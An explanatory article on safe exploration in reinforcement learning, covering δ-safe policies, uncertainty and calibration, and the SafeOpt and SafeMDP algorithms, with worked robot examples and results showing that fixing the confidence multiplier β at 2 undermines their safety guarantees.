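# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: how cautious methods work, and why they miss flaws in the agent's own representation

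## What safe exploration is, and the terms it uses

Safe exploration is the problem of keeping a reinforcement learning agent from doing serious harm while it learns. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. This has worked very well in board games and video games, where a bad move only loses points and the agent can start a new game. Restarting can't undo the harm from a mistake with a robot, a car or a power grid, so work on safe exploration restricts what the agent may try. Most methods estimate how dangerous an action might be and how uncertain that estimate is, then permit only the actions that still look acceptable when the uncertainty is counted as added danger.

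### The learning loop

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, sets out the loop in its general form. The world is in some state, meaning its full condition at that moment. The agent receives an observation, for instance a camera image, and uses it to update an internal summary of its situation. That summary goes to the policy, the rule that picks an action. The action changes the state of the world, a new observation arrives, and a reward, a single number, scores the step. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time $t$ is

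$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

At the start, the agent has little information about which actions lead to high returns, and it can get more from the environment only by acting and observing the result. Always taking the action with the highest estimated return is a poor strategy, because the agent may never try some actions and may never retry others that did badly the first time. Standard algorithms therefore make the agent explore. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. The R-MAX algorithm treats every poorly known action as though it earned the maximum possible reward, which leads the agent to try it.

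### When one mistake is final

Suppose a wheeled robot is learning its way around an upstairs landing. It has four possible moves, and at the edge of the landing one of them takes it down the staircase. With ε at 0.1, the robot picks a random move on one step in ten, and one random move in four takes it over the edge. If the move it rates best is never that one, each step at the edge carries a 2.5% chance of a fall, and after a hundred such steps the robot has about an 8% chance of still being upstairs. R-MAX is worse because the robot has never gone down the stairs, so that move carries the full bonus. A large negative reward for falling doesn't prevent the first fall either, because the agent learns about the penalty only by falling.

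Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, traced the problem to ergodicity, the assumption behind most exploration algorithms that some policy leads from any state to any other. Roughly, this means the agent can recover from every mistake. Their counterexample is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. They proposed allowing only δ-safe exploration policies. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent, some return policy would bring it back to its starting state with probability at least δ.

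That "some" means a return policy that works given what the agent knows. Suppose the agent has two equally likely maps of the world, and from a certain place the road home is the upper one on the first map and the lower one on the second. Going there is unsafe even though both maps contain a way back, because the agent won't know which road to take. This requirement makes the condition hard to check. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is likely. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but it explores less as a result.

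Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) point out in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that safe exploration is almost impossible if the agent starts with no model of the environment, because it could learn about unsafe transitions only by making them. Even a little prior knowledge can help a lot. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) compare buying a tiger with buying a book about tigers. It takes very little knowledge of tigers to see that the book is the safer way to learn about them.

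Engineers often build in knowledge of hazards by hand, for instance by programming a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when designers can list the hazards in advance, which Amodei and colleagues doubt anyone could do for an agent running a power grid. An accurate simulator largely removes the problem, because the agent can make its dangerous mistakes there, but robotics and driving rarely have one that is accurate enough.

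### Three things "safe" can mean

Researchers use "safe" for guarantees of very different strength. The strictest is that the agent never violates a constraint during learning. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of limits that must hold at every step, such as the torque on a robot arm, where one excess can ruin the hardware, or the distance between a car and its surroundings.

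Since the agent's knowledge is incomplete, a safety guarantee usually holds only with some probability. For example, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that every policy its algorithm runs stays within the safety limits with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of learning iterations. For a fixed δ, the guarantee weakens as T grows. If δ is 0.0001, the guaranteed probability is at least 90% for 1,000 iterations, but only 50% for 5,000.

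A second aim is to limit the average harm during learning. The designer assigns a cost to bad events and requires the expected total cost of each episode (one run of the task) to stay under a budget. The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. If a fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per episode, the agent can average ten falls per 1,000 episodes and still meet the requirement. This rule is sensible for minor harm such as scuffed paint, but it is no use for the staircase.

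The third aim is for the final policy to be safe, regardless of what happened during training. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) separates existing algorithms that try to guarantee safety during training from those that try to reach the required level of safety only once learning has converged. The second kind suits training in a simulator, but it doesn't count as safe exploration under the definition that Yang and colleagues use, which requires every intermediate policy to be safe.

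Some published guarantees don't fit neatly under one aim. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write that poor performance during learning is tolerable but that safety has to hold in every episode, and they prove that it does with high probability. Their guarantee limits the expected cost in each episode, so an individual accident is still compatible with the theorem. To interpret a claim of safety "throughout learning", a reader therefore needs to know which quantity the limit applies to.

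### The world and the agent's description of it

Much of the theory assumes that the agent observes the state of the world directly. Murphy acknowledges that this is a simplification, which lets one symbol stand for the world's state, the observation and the agent's internal state. In general, the agent gets a partial and noisy observation, which it then compresses further.

An agent's representation is the set of features, designed or learned, that it uses to describe the world. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a learned representation as a function from a sequence of observations to a smaller space, on which the policy operates. Discarding irrelevant detail speeds up learning and helps the agent generalise, but the policy can respond only to differences that the representation preserves.

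If the landing robot's representation consists only of its distances to the nearest wall ahead, behind, left and right, it leaves out the drop, which is part of the state of the world. Some spot in a ground-floor corridor may well yield the same four numbers. This is called state aliasing. Murphy gives the example of an image of a door, which could fit many places, each perhaps calling for a different action. An agent that remembers earlier observations can sometimes tell such places apart. However, the formal guarantees of Wendl and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues start from the simple case in which the policy takes the state itself as its input.

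### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, explains the standard division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, and more data of the same sort cannot remove it. For example, repeated ruler measurements of a table keep varying however many are taken. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. A classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat will do badly on cats until someone adds more cat pictures.

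Both kinds of uncertainty are present when the robot crosses a floor on which its wheels slip on one step in ten, with no pattern its sensors can detect. After 10 steps and 1 slip, its estimate of the slip rate is 10%, with a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. After 1,000 steps and 100 slips, the estimate is still 10%, but the standard error is below one percentage point. The epistemic uncertainty is almost gone, but the aleatoric uncertainty is unchanged, because the next step still has a one-in-ten chance of a slip.

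Exploration can reduce only the epistemic part of uncertainty, so safe exploration methods track that part. Wendl and colleagues, for instance, use a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow an action. They give each prediction an epistemic margin of error that shrinks as data come in, and they account for random noise in a separate term.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic can depend on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is ordinarily considered random but would be more predictable to anyone who knew the coin's full physical state. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the two-way division and proposes a replacement. Valdenegro-Toro counts a badly chosen model as epistemic uncertainty, although more data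 alone may not fix it.

The rough split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is still useful, but the line between them can move. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, notes that supposedly irreducible uncertainty can shrink when someone measures an additional feature. If the robot's slips all happen on polished tiles, for example, a gloss sensor would make them predictable.

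### Calibration

A cautious agent needs uncertainty estimates that are right, and the technical word for right is calibrated. It has two uses.

One kind of calibration concerns probabilities. Events that a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 should happen about 80% of the time (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018, *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*). If the robot puts the risk of slipping at 10% on each of 200 steps, it should slip about 20 times. If it slips 60 times, it was badly overconfident about its footing. Valdenegro-Toro ranks overconfidence as the worst kind of miscalibration because it gives a false sense of security.

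The usual calibration check groups predictions by their stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share that came true. Averaging over the groups can hide a large error in one of them. Suppose the robot rates 900 moves as 99% safe, and 891 of them are. It rates another 100 as 90% safe, and only 60 are. The expected calibration error, which weights each group's gap by its share of the predictions, is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, which looks acceptable. The maximum calibration error is 0.30. Safe exploration is a risk-averse application, and Valdenegro-Toro recommends using the maximum for those.

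The other use concerns intervals. If the robot gives a 90% interval each time it predicts its braking distance, the true distance should fall inside about nine times in ten. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example of failure in which only 2 cases out of 10 fall within the 90% intervals. Coverage alone is easy to achieve with very wide intervals, such as zero to a hundred metres for a small robot. Kuleshov and colleagues note that good forecasts also have to be sharp, which for an interval means narrow.

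Nine in ten would be far too little for a safety proof. Wendl and colleagues count a model as well-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true behaviour of the world $f$ stays within the stated margin of the prediction $\mu_n$,

$$|f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n \sigma_n(s,a),$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$ and in every episode $n$ at once. Here $\sigma_n$ is the epistemic uncertainty and $\beta_n$ a factor that widens the margin. Yang and colleagues drop even the probability: the true next state must always be among those that the model allows.

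Confidence that each interval is right is much weaker than confidence that all of them are right at once. If the robot has a separate 99% interval for each of 200 spots on the floor, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 intervals are right is about 13%. Proofs that all the intervals are right with high probability rely on assumptions about how smoothly the world varies, and often use Gaussian processes, a statistical tool for predicting an unknown function from a few measurements.

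All of these checks rely on the agent's own description of the world. The robot that estimates a 10% risk of slipping on every step passes the frequency test because it slips about 100 times in 1,000 steps, even though it slips every time on polished tiles. Cautious methods act on the agent's estimate of danger, widened to allow for the error the agent expects, so they can miss a danger that depends on something the agent cannot represent.

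## Exploring outward from a region known to be safe

One cautious way to learn is to start from something that already works and move away from it a little at a time. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter, who spins up the blades until the machine barely lifts off, puts it down and tries again. For a long while the novice stays low enough to land safely just by cutting the power. An algorithm that copies this needs a rule for how much a test at one point reveals about nearby points, which the best-known methods get from a Gaussian process.

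### Predicting safety at untested points

Suppose engineers want to raise the landing robot's top speed. Let $x$ be the increase over the factory setting, in metres per second, and let $f(x)$ be the distance in metres the robot has to spare when it brakes for the edge of the stairs. Each test run gives one noisy reading of $f$ at one value of $x$. Infinitely many curves pass close to any handful of readings, and a Gaussian process assigns probabilities to those curves. In their textbook chapter *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Here the variables are the unknown values $f(x)$, one for each speed setting.

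The kernel $k(x,x')$ ties these variables together. Distill's *A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes* (2019) describes it as a measure of similarity between two points. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x')^2\right),$$

which is close to 1 for neighbouring settings and close to 0 for distant ones. Dividing the distance $x-x'$ by a number called the length-scale stretches or shrinks the curve. The length-scale is roughly how far one has to move before $f$ can change much.

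After $t$ readings, which form the list $y$, the Gaussian process gives every setting a mean and a standard deviation, whether or not the robot has tried that setting:

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

$$\sigma_t(x) = \sqrt{k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x)}$$

$K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values between every pair of settings already tried, $k_t(x)$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and each of those settings, $\lambda$ is the variance of the measurement noise, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formulas assume a mean of zero before any data arrive. The posterior mean $\mu_t(x)$ is a weighted sum of the readings. The posterior standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$ is the square root of the posterior variance, which is the variance before any data, $k(x,x)$, minus the reduction due to the readings.

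With a single noise-free reading of 0.8 at $x = 0$, the formulas shrink to $\mu = 0.8\,k(x,0)$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{1 - k(x,0)^2}$.

| Distance from the reading | Kernel value | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

The standard deviation $\sigma$ is small near the reading and almost back to its starting value two units away. As Rasmussen and Williams point out, the variance depends on where the measurements were taken and not on their values, so 0.8 does not appear in the formula for $\sigma$. A reading of −3 at the same place would have changed every mean in the table and left every standard deviation the same. So for a fixed kernel, $\sigma$ measures only how near the robot has tested to a given point, with nearness defined by the kernel.

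### How SafeOpt works

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that uses these predictions. It searches a finite set $D$ of settings for the one with the highest $f$, and every setting it tries must satisfy $f(x) \ge h$, where $h$ is a safety threshold. In the original version, $f$ measures both quality and safety. For example, a film recommender looks for films a user will love but must never suggest one the user will hate. Berkenkamp (2016) extended the method to several separate safety constraints for use on robots.

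SafeOpt needs one more piece of knowledge, a limit $L$ on how fast $f$ can change. This is the Lipschitz constant, and it means that

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,d(x,x')$$

for any two settings, where $d$ is the distance between them. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. The designer supplies a seed set $S_0$ of settings that are already known to be safe, along with $h$, $L$ and the kernel.
2. For every setting, the algorithm computes the interval $\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$. (Sui and colleagues write the multiplier as $\sqrt{\beta_t}$. The form here is the one in Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*.) It keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals for that setting, so an interval can narrow but never widen. Call the lower end $l_t(x)$ and the upper end $u_t(x)$.
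3. It enlarges the safe set:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' \in D : l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\}$$

4. Within the safe set it looks for settings worth testing. Some are potential expanders: a reading as high as $u_t(x)$ would certify at least one new setting. Others are potential maximisers, whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set, so they could still turn out to be the best.
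5. It tests whichever of these candidates has the widest interval, adds the reading to the Gaussian process, and goes back to step 2.

The formula in step 3 adds a new setting $x'$ to the set if some setting already in it has a lower bound high enough that $f(x')$ would stay at or above the threshold even with the steepest possible fall between the two. The algorithm uses only the lower bounds to determine which settings it may try. It then uses the upper bounds to choose among the permitted settings, where optimism can at worst waste a test.

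### The safe set growing, in numbers

If $h = 0$ and $L = 1$, each extra metre per second reduces the spare distance by at most one metre. If the lower bound on $f(0)$ is 0.6 after some runs at the factory setting, the spare distance must be at least 0.3 at $x = 0.3$ and at least 0 at $x = 0.6$. The safe set therefore includes every setting within 0.6 of the factory one.

The robot now tests the fastest speed it is allowed, $x = 0.6$, and after a few runs the lower bound there is 0.5. That certifies another 0.5, up to $x = 1.1$. Before these runs, the engineers could prove only that the value there wasn't negative, so almost all of the extra reach comes from the new measurements.

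| Setting tested | Lower bound after testing | Safe set now reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The steps get shorter as the robot approaches real danger, and they stop at 1.5. If noise keeps the robot from estimating $f$ to better than 0.05, the true spare distance at that point may be 0.05 metres, and slightly higher speeds would be safe, but the robot cannot certify them. Raising $L$ to 2 would halve every step, so the first test would clear only 0.3 instead of 0.6.

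The known safe region can also stop growing permanently when unsafe settings separate it from other safe ones. For example, a fan may shake dangerously at medium speeds but run smoothly at high ones. If SafeOpt started from low speeds, it would never certify the high speeds as safe, because on a line any chain of certificates would have to pass through the unsafe speeds. Sui and colleagues accept this limit and judge the algorithm against the best setting it could reach safely from the seed, which may be much worse than the best setting overall.

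Their theorem assumes that $f$ respects $L$, the seed is safe, the kernel suits $f$ and $\beta_t$ is large enough. Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every setting the algorithm tries is safe, and after a finite number of tests it has found one within $\varepsilon$ of the best reachable value. The $\delta$ covers the whole run, however long it lasts, so the guarantee doesn't weaken with each iteration. The number of tests in the theorem grows with the size of the reachable set and with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the tolerated error at least quadruples it.

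### Certifying settings without L

Engineers often don't know a good value for $L$. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) say it is hard to tune in practice, and they drop it. Their safe set contains the starting point and every setting whose lower bound meets the threshold, $\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x) \ge h$. Sui and colleagues had already noted that SafeOpt could work this way.

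For the reading of 0.8 in the first table, with $\beta = 2$, the lower bound half a unit away is $0.71 - 0.94 = -0.23$, and the certified region ends a little short of 0.4. A limit of $L = 1$ would have certified everything within 0.8. The Gaussian process is more cautious here, but a longer length-scale would reverse that, and without $L$ the kernel alone determines how far the agent may go.

Bottero and colleagues also change how the agent chooses its next test. SafeOpt picks the candidate setting whose value is most uncertain, but the sensor may be so noisy there that another reading would reveal little. Their algorithm picks the safe setting whose reading should, on average, remove the most doubt about whether some other setting is safe.

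### How SafeOpt did in tests

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that always tries the setting with the highest upper bound, and with Safe-UCB, which does the same but only inside the certified safe set. On 100 random functions, GP-UCB often sampled below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB almost never did. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it skipped the mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set, which are the ones that extend it.

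In a test on recorded film ratings, all three algorithms started from *Return of the Jedi*, which one user had rated 5. SafeOpt's first four suggestions, including *Stargate* and *Heavy Metal*, all scored above the threshold, but GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, did not. Another test used recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries. The algorithms had to choose how to place stimulating electrodes, and a bad choice is often painful. GP-UCB broke the safety limit quickly, whereas the cautious algorithms covered a large part of the reachable set first.

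These results are good evidence that the algorithm performs as the theorem guarantees when the theorem applies, but weaker evidence that the theorem applies to a new problem. The random functions came from the same kind of Gaussian process that the algorithm assumes. For the spinal cord test, the researchers fitted the kernel to 351 recorded stimulations, but an engineer with an untested machine has no such recordings.

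Researchers have applied SafeOpt to physical systems. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used it to tune the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies a version of it to radio network coverage, with the same lower-bound test for safety.

### When a harmless state has no way back

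SafeOpt chooses settings, which an engineer can change back after a bad reading, but an agent that moves through the world can't always return to an earlier state. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a skier who avoids any slope that leads into a valley with no lift, because the skier couldn't get back out, even though nothing in the valley is harmful.

This is why their δ-safe policies must leave the agent able to return to its starting state with probability at least $\delta$. That probability accounts for both randomness in the world and the agent's uncertainty about it. Their proof that the exact requirement is NP-hard reduces 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, to a safe exploration problem.

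The shortcut of planning in the average of all the worlds the agent thinks possible fails because averaging turns epistemic uncertainty, about which world the agent is in, into aleatoric uncertainty, which repeated attempts can overcome. Suppose a door on a robot's way home is either permanently locked or always open, with equal odds. In the averaged model, each push opens the door with probability one half, so a robot that keeps pushing will eventually get through. In reality, there is a one-half chance that the door is locked and the robot will never get through.

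Moldovan and Abbeel correct the average by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. If a move either always works or never does, and the agent thinks it will work with probability $p$, the penalty is $2p(1-p)$. This is zero when the agent is sure either way and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at even odds, as with the door. The algorithm first finds the best policy for getting back from every state. It then finds the exploration policy that gathers the most information while keeping a lower bound on the chance of return above $\delta$. After each move, it plans again with what it has learned.

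The penalty makes the algorithm more cautious than it needs to be. In one small grid world, a move had an 80% chance of leaving a way back, but the algorithm made it only when $\delta$ was 0.6 or less, because it counted the risk of failure twice.

In a simulation on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, a rover with the safety constraint still learned more than one without it, which soon got stuck in a crater. Moldovan and Abbeel measured learning by how much uncertainty about the terrain each run removed.

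| Safety level $\delta$ | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

A rover that applied the constraint to the averaged map did as badly as the one with no constraint, even with $\delta$ at 0.98. An agent that strands itself early explores very little afterwards, which explains these figures and is true beyond the one stretch of terrain they come from.

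### Safe, reachable and returnable

Moldovan and Abbeel also argue against the idea behind SafeOpt, that states can be sorted into safe and unsafe. Suppose a loose floorboard traps a robot on one crossing in ten. A policy that crosses it once meets a safety level of 0.9, but one that crosses it fifty times leaves the robot only about a 0.5% chance of still being free. Because the risk depends on how often the policy uses the board, safety has to be judged for the whole policy rather than for each state.

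*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) avoids the objection by assuming that every move has a fixed outcome, which the agent knows in advance. Whether a state has a way back therefore doesn't change, however often the agent visits. The agent still has to learn the safety value $r(s)$ of each state, which the paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, predicts with a Gaussian process, as SafeOpt does.

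SafeMDP first computes $S_t$, the states whose safety value must be above the threshold given the lower bounds and $L$. It then keeps only those that also satisfy two conditions about movement:

$$\hat S_t = \{s \in S_t : s \in R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1}) \cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t, \hat S_{t-1})\}$$

The set $R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})$ contains the states that the agent can reach in one move from its previous safe set, and $\bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t, \hat S_{t-1})$ contains the states from which it can return there without leaving $S_t$. The algorithm finds the returnable states by working backwards from the previous safe set. It adds every certified state that has an action leading into the set, and repeats until there are no more states to add.

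If the landing has a ledge that the robot can roll off without damage but can't climb, SafeMDP keeps the robot off the floor below. That floor passes the safety test and is one move away, but no action leads back up. If the robot later certifies a ramp from the lower floor round to the landing, it can return, so the lower floor joins the safe set. Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP then picks the most uncertain state that could expand the safe set. The robot travels there by the shortest path through certified states and takes a measurement, which SafeMDP uses to update its predictions.

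Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state and explores everything it could have reached safely, up to the accuracy of its measurements. They tested the method on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover couldn't leave. The rover fails on slopes above 30°, and they set the limit at 25°, a climb of about 47 cm per metre.

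Each variant of the algorithm ran for 525 measurements or until its first unsafe action. The full version covered more than 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. Without the return condition, the rover never tried a slope that was too steep, but it quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety condition, it crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. A version that met both conditions but ignored which states could expand the safe set was safe but slow. The experiment supports the claim that an agent needs both safety and returnability. It is weaker evidence for the probability stated in the theorem, because the researchers tuned the kernel to the terrain grid and fixed $\beta$ at 2, although the proof calls for a larger value.

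The assumption that moves are predictable fails when wheels slip. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to moves with random outcomes whose probabilities the robot knows. The robot may take an action only if every place where it might end up is certified and still has a way back, despite any further slips. This answers the floorboard objection by forbidding even one crossing of any board that might trap the robot. In continuous spaces the full check takes too much computation, so the method drops the requirement for a way back. The robot then stays within the safety limit at each moment but may get stuck.

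### What the guarantee takes as given

The proofs are sound, and each holds under conditions that the agent has no way to verify by exploring. Someone has to supply them.

- The agent starts somewhere safe. Turchetta and colleagues also need safe paths connecting all the starting states. This hasn't gone away with newer methods: *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still requires a non-empty set of initial safe settings. For a machine that already works this is usually easy to meet, and for a new one it may be the hardest part.

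- The safety function is smooth, and for methods that use $L$, the designer has a valid value for it. Floor height at the top of a staircase isn't smooth, because it drops all at once, and no series of measurements on the landing would give warning. The designer would have to choose a quantity that changes gradually, such as distance to the edge, and give the robot a sensor for it. Nor can the agent safely find $L$ by experiment. As Fiedler and colleagues point out, estimating it takes tests that would themselves already have to be safe.

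- The kernel suits the function. In technical terms, $f$ must have a bounded norm in the space of functions that belongs to the kernel, which roughly means that it can't be much more jagged than the kernel allows. The value of $\beta_t$ in the proofs depends on that bound, and a real problem seldom comes with one.

- The intervals are correct for every setting and every round at once, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. This depends on the noise as well as on $\beta_t$. The intervals in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), for example, come from results for noise with the same spread everywhere. In practice implementations often fix $\beta_t$ at 2, 3 or 4, which Fiedler and colleagues show gives up the guarantee.

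- The inputs include everything on which safety depends. Shinde and colleagues state this openly, as full observability of the state. In SafeOpt it is part of the notation, because $f(x)$ assigns one safety value to each $x$, and a robot whose $x$ records speed but not whether the floor is wet has no such function to learn.

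## What happens when the confidence intervals are wrong

Even if the robot's inputs include everything its safety depends on, the guarantee holds only if the intervals $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$ contain the true safety value at every setting. Because $\beta$ determines how wide the intervals are, choosing it well is important, and not only in SafeOpt. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe this use of Gaussian processes as common.

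### What β has to contain

Fiedler and colleagues derive a valid $\beta$ from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. With it, the intervals hold for every setting and every round at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right) + 2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}$$

$B$ is an upper bound on the norm of the unknown safety function, which the next part explains. $R$ is the size of the noise, or its standard deviation if the noise follows a bell curve. $K_t$ and $\lambda$ are the kernel matrix and the noise variance from the Gaussian process formulas. The determinant grows with each reading, and grows faster when the readings come from settings the kernel treats as dissimilar.

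With $R = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about 4.1 after 20 readings at a single setting, and about 10.1 after 20 readings at settings so far apart that the kernel treats them as unrelated. More data doesn't make the predictions worse, because $\sigma$ shrinks wherever the robot has tested.

If there is no noise, the second term is zero and $\beta$ equals $B$. The true value can then lie up to $B$ standard deviations from the prediction. Collecting more data does not reduce $B$, and someone has to supply it before the first test.

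### The norm, and why nobody knows it in advance

The norm measures how large and how jagged a function is, relative to a particular kernel. Fiedler and colleagues describe it as a "generalized energy" that penalises rapid oscillation. The functions that belong to a kernel are sums of kernel-shaped bumps (or limits of such sums), $f(x) = \sum_i a_i k(x, x_i)$, and the norm comes from the heights and positions of the bumps:

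$$\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j)$$

A single bump of height 2 has norm 2. A sudden drop requires a tall positive bump right beside a deep negative one. The two mostly cancel, so the curve's values stay moderate while its norm becomes large.

Suppose the landing robot's spare braking distance is 1 metre at one speed setting and −1 metre at a higher one. With the squared exponential kernel, any curve through both points has a norm of at least $\sqrt{2/(1-k)}$, where $k$ is the kernel value between the two settings.

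| Distance between the two settings | Smallest possible norm |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 20 |

These are minimum values. A curve that also wiggles between the two settings has a higher norm, and two readings can't rule it out. Measurements can therefore give a lower bound on the norm, but a safety proof requires an upper bound, which depends on how the curve behaves at settings the robot hasn't tested.

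Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Some require exact values of $f$, and the numerical methods generally produce lower bounds. An engineer can interpret $L$ as a limit on how many metres of spare distance can be lost for each extra metre per second, but the norm has no such everyday meaning. The engineer also can't find $B$ by trial and error, because the safety limit applies from the first test.

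The norm also depends on the kernel. If the length-scale is four times too long, settings 2 apart are as strongly correlated as settings 0.5 apart should be, and the smallest possible norm for the same fall rises from 1.5 to 4.1. A value of $B$ that was valid for the right kernel may therefore be too small for the wrong one.

### Fixing β at 2

Fiedler and colleagues reported that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of used a constant or another rule of thumb for $\beta$. The valid formulas in common use were often so cautious that they could prevent exploration altogether.

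The usual reason for choosing 2 is that about 95% of a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of its centre. But that 95% applies to each setting separately, not to all of them at once, and only if the safety function is a random draw from the Gaussian process used to model it.

To measure how often the confidence intervals fail, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, length-scale and noise variance. Only $\beta$ was wrong, because they set it to 2 when it should have been above 10. They counted a failure whenever the function left the confidence interval at any point on a fine grid. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function produced a failure, with a standard deviation of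 3,882.

That standard deviation is more informative than the average. With a mean of 2,727, it could be at most about 4,450, and only if the interval failed either always or never for each function. The actual figure is close to that, so most of the failures must have come from functions for which the interval failed most of the time. An engineer has only one function and doesn't know whether it is one of these.

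A wrong confidence interval doesn't always lead to an unsafe test, because the function may rise above the interval or leave it in a region that is safe anyway. The researchers therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, with $\beta = 2$ and a slightly cautious value of $L$. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included an unsafe test.

They had chosen that function because it produced many violations. The average over all 100 functions was 3.95%. Choosing a bad case is a fair way to test a guarantee meant to hold for every function that meets its assumptions. The average is a better guide to how often a new machine would have an accident, provided the machine resembles the random functions.

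### Computing β, and the price of caution

The obvious fix is to compute $\beta$ from the formula, and Fiedler and colleagues call the result Real-β-SafeOpt. They ran it with $\delta = 0.01$ and three values of $B$, when the true norm was 10. In the table, "final quality" is how far the algorithm's final recommended setting lay above the safety threshold, as a share of the maximum possible.

| How $\beta$ was set | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final quality |
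|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Formula, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula, $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Formula, $B = 20$ (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |

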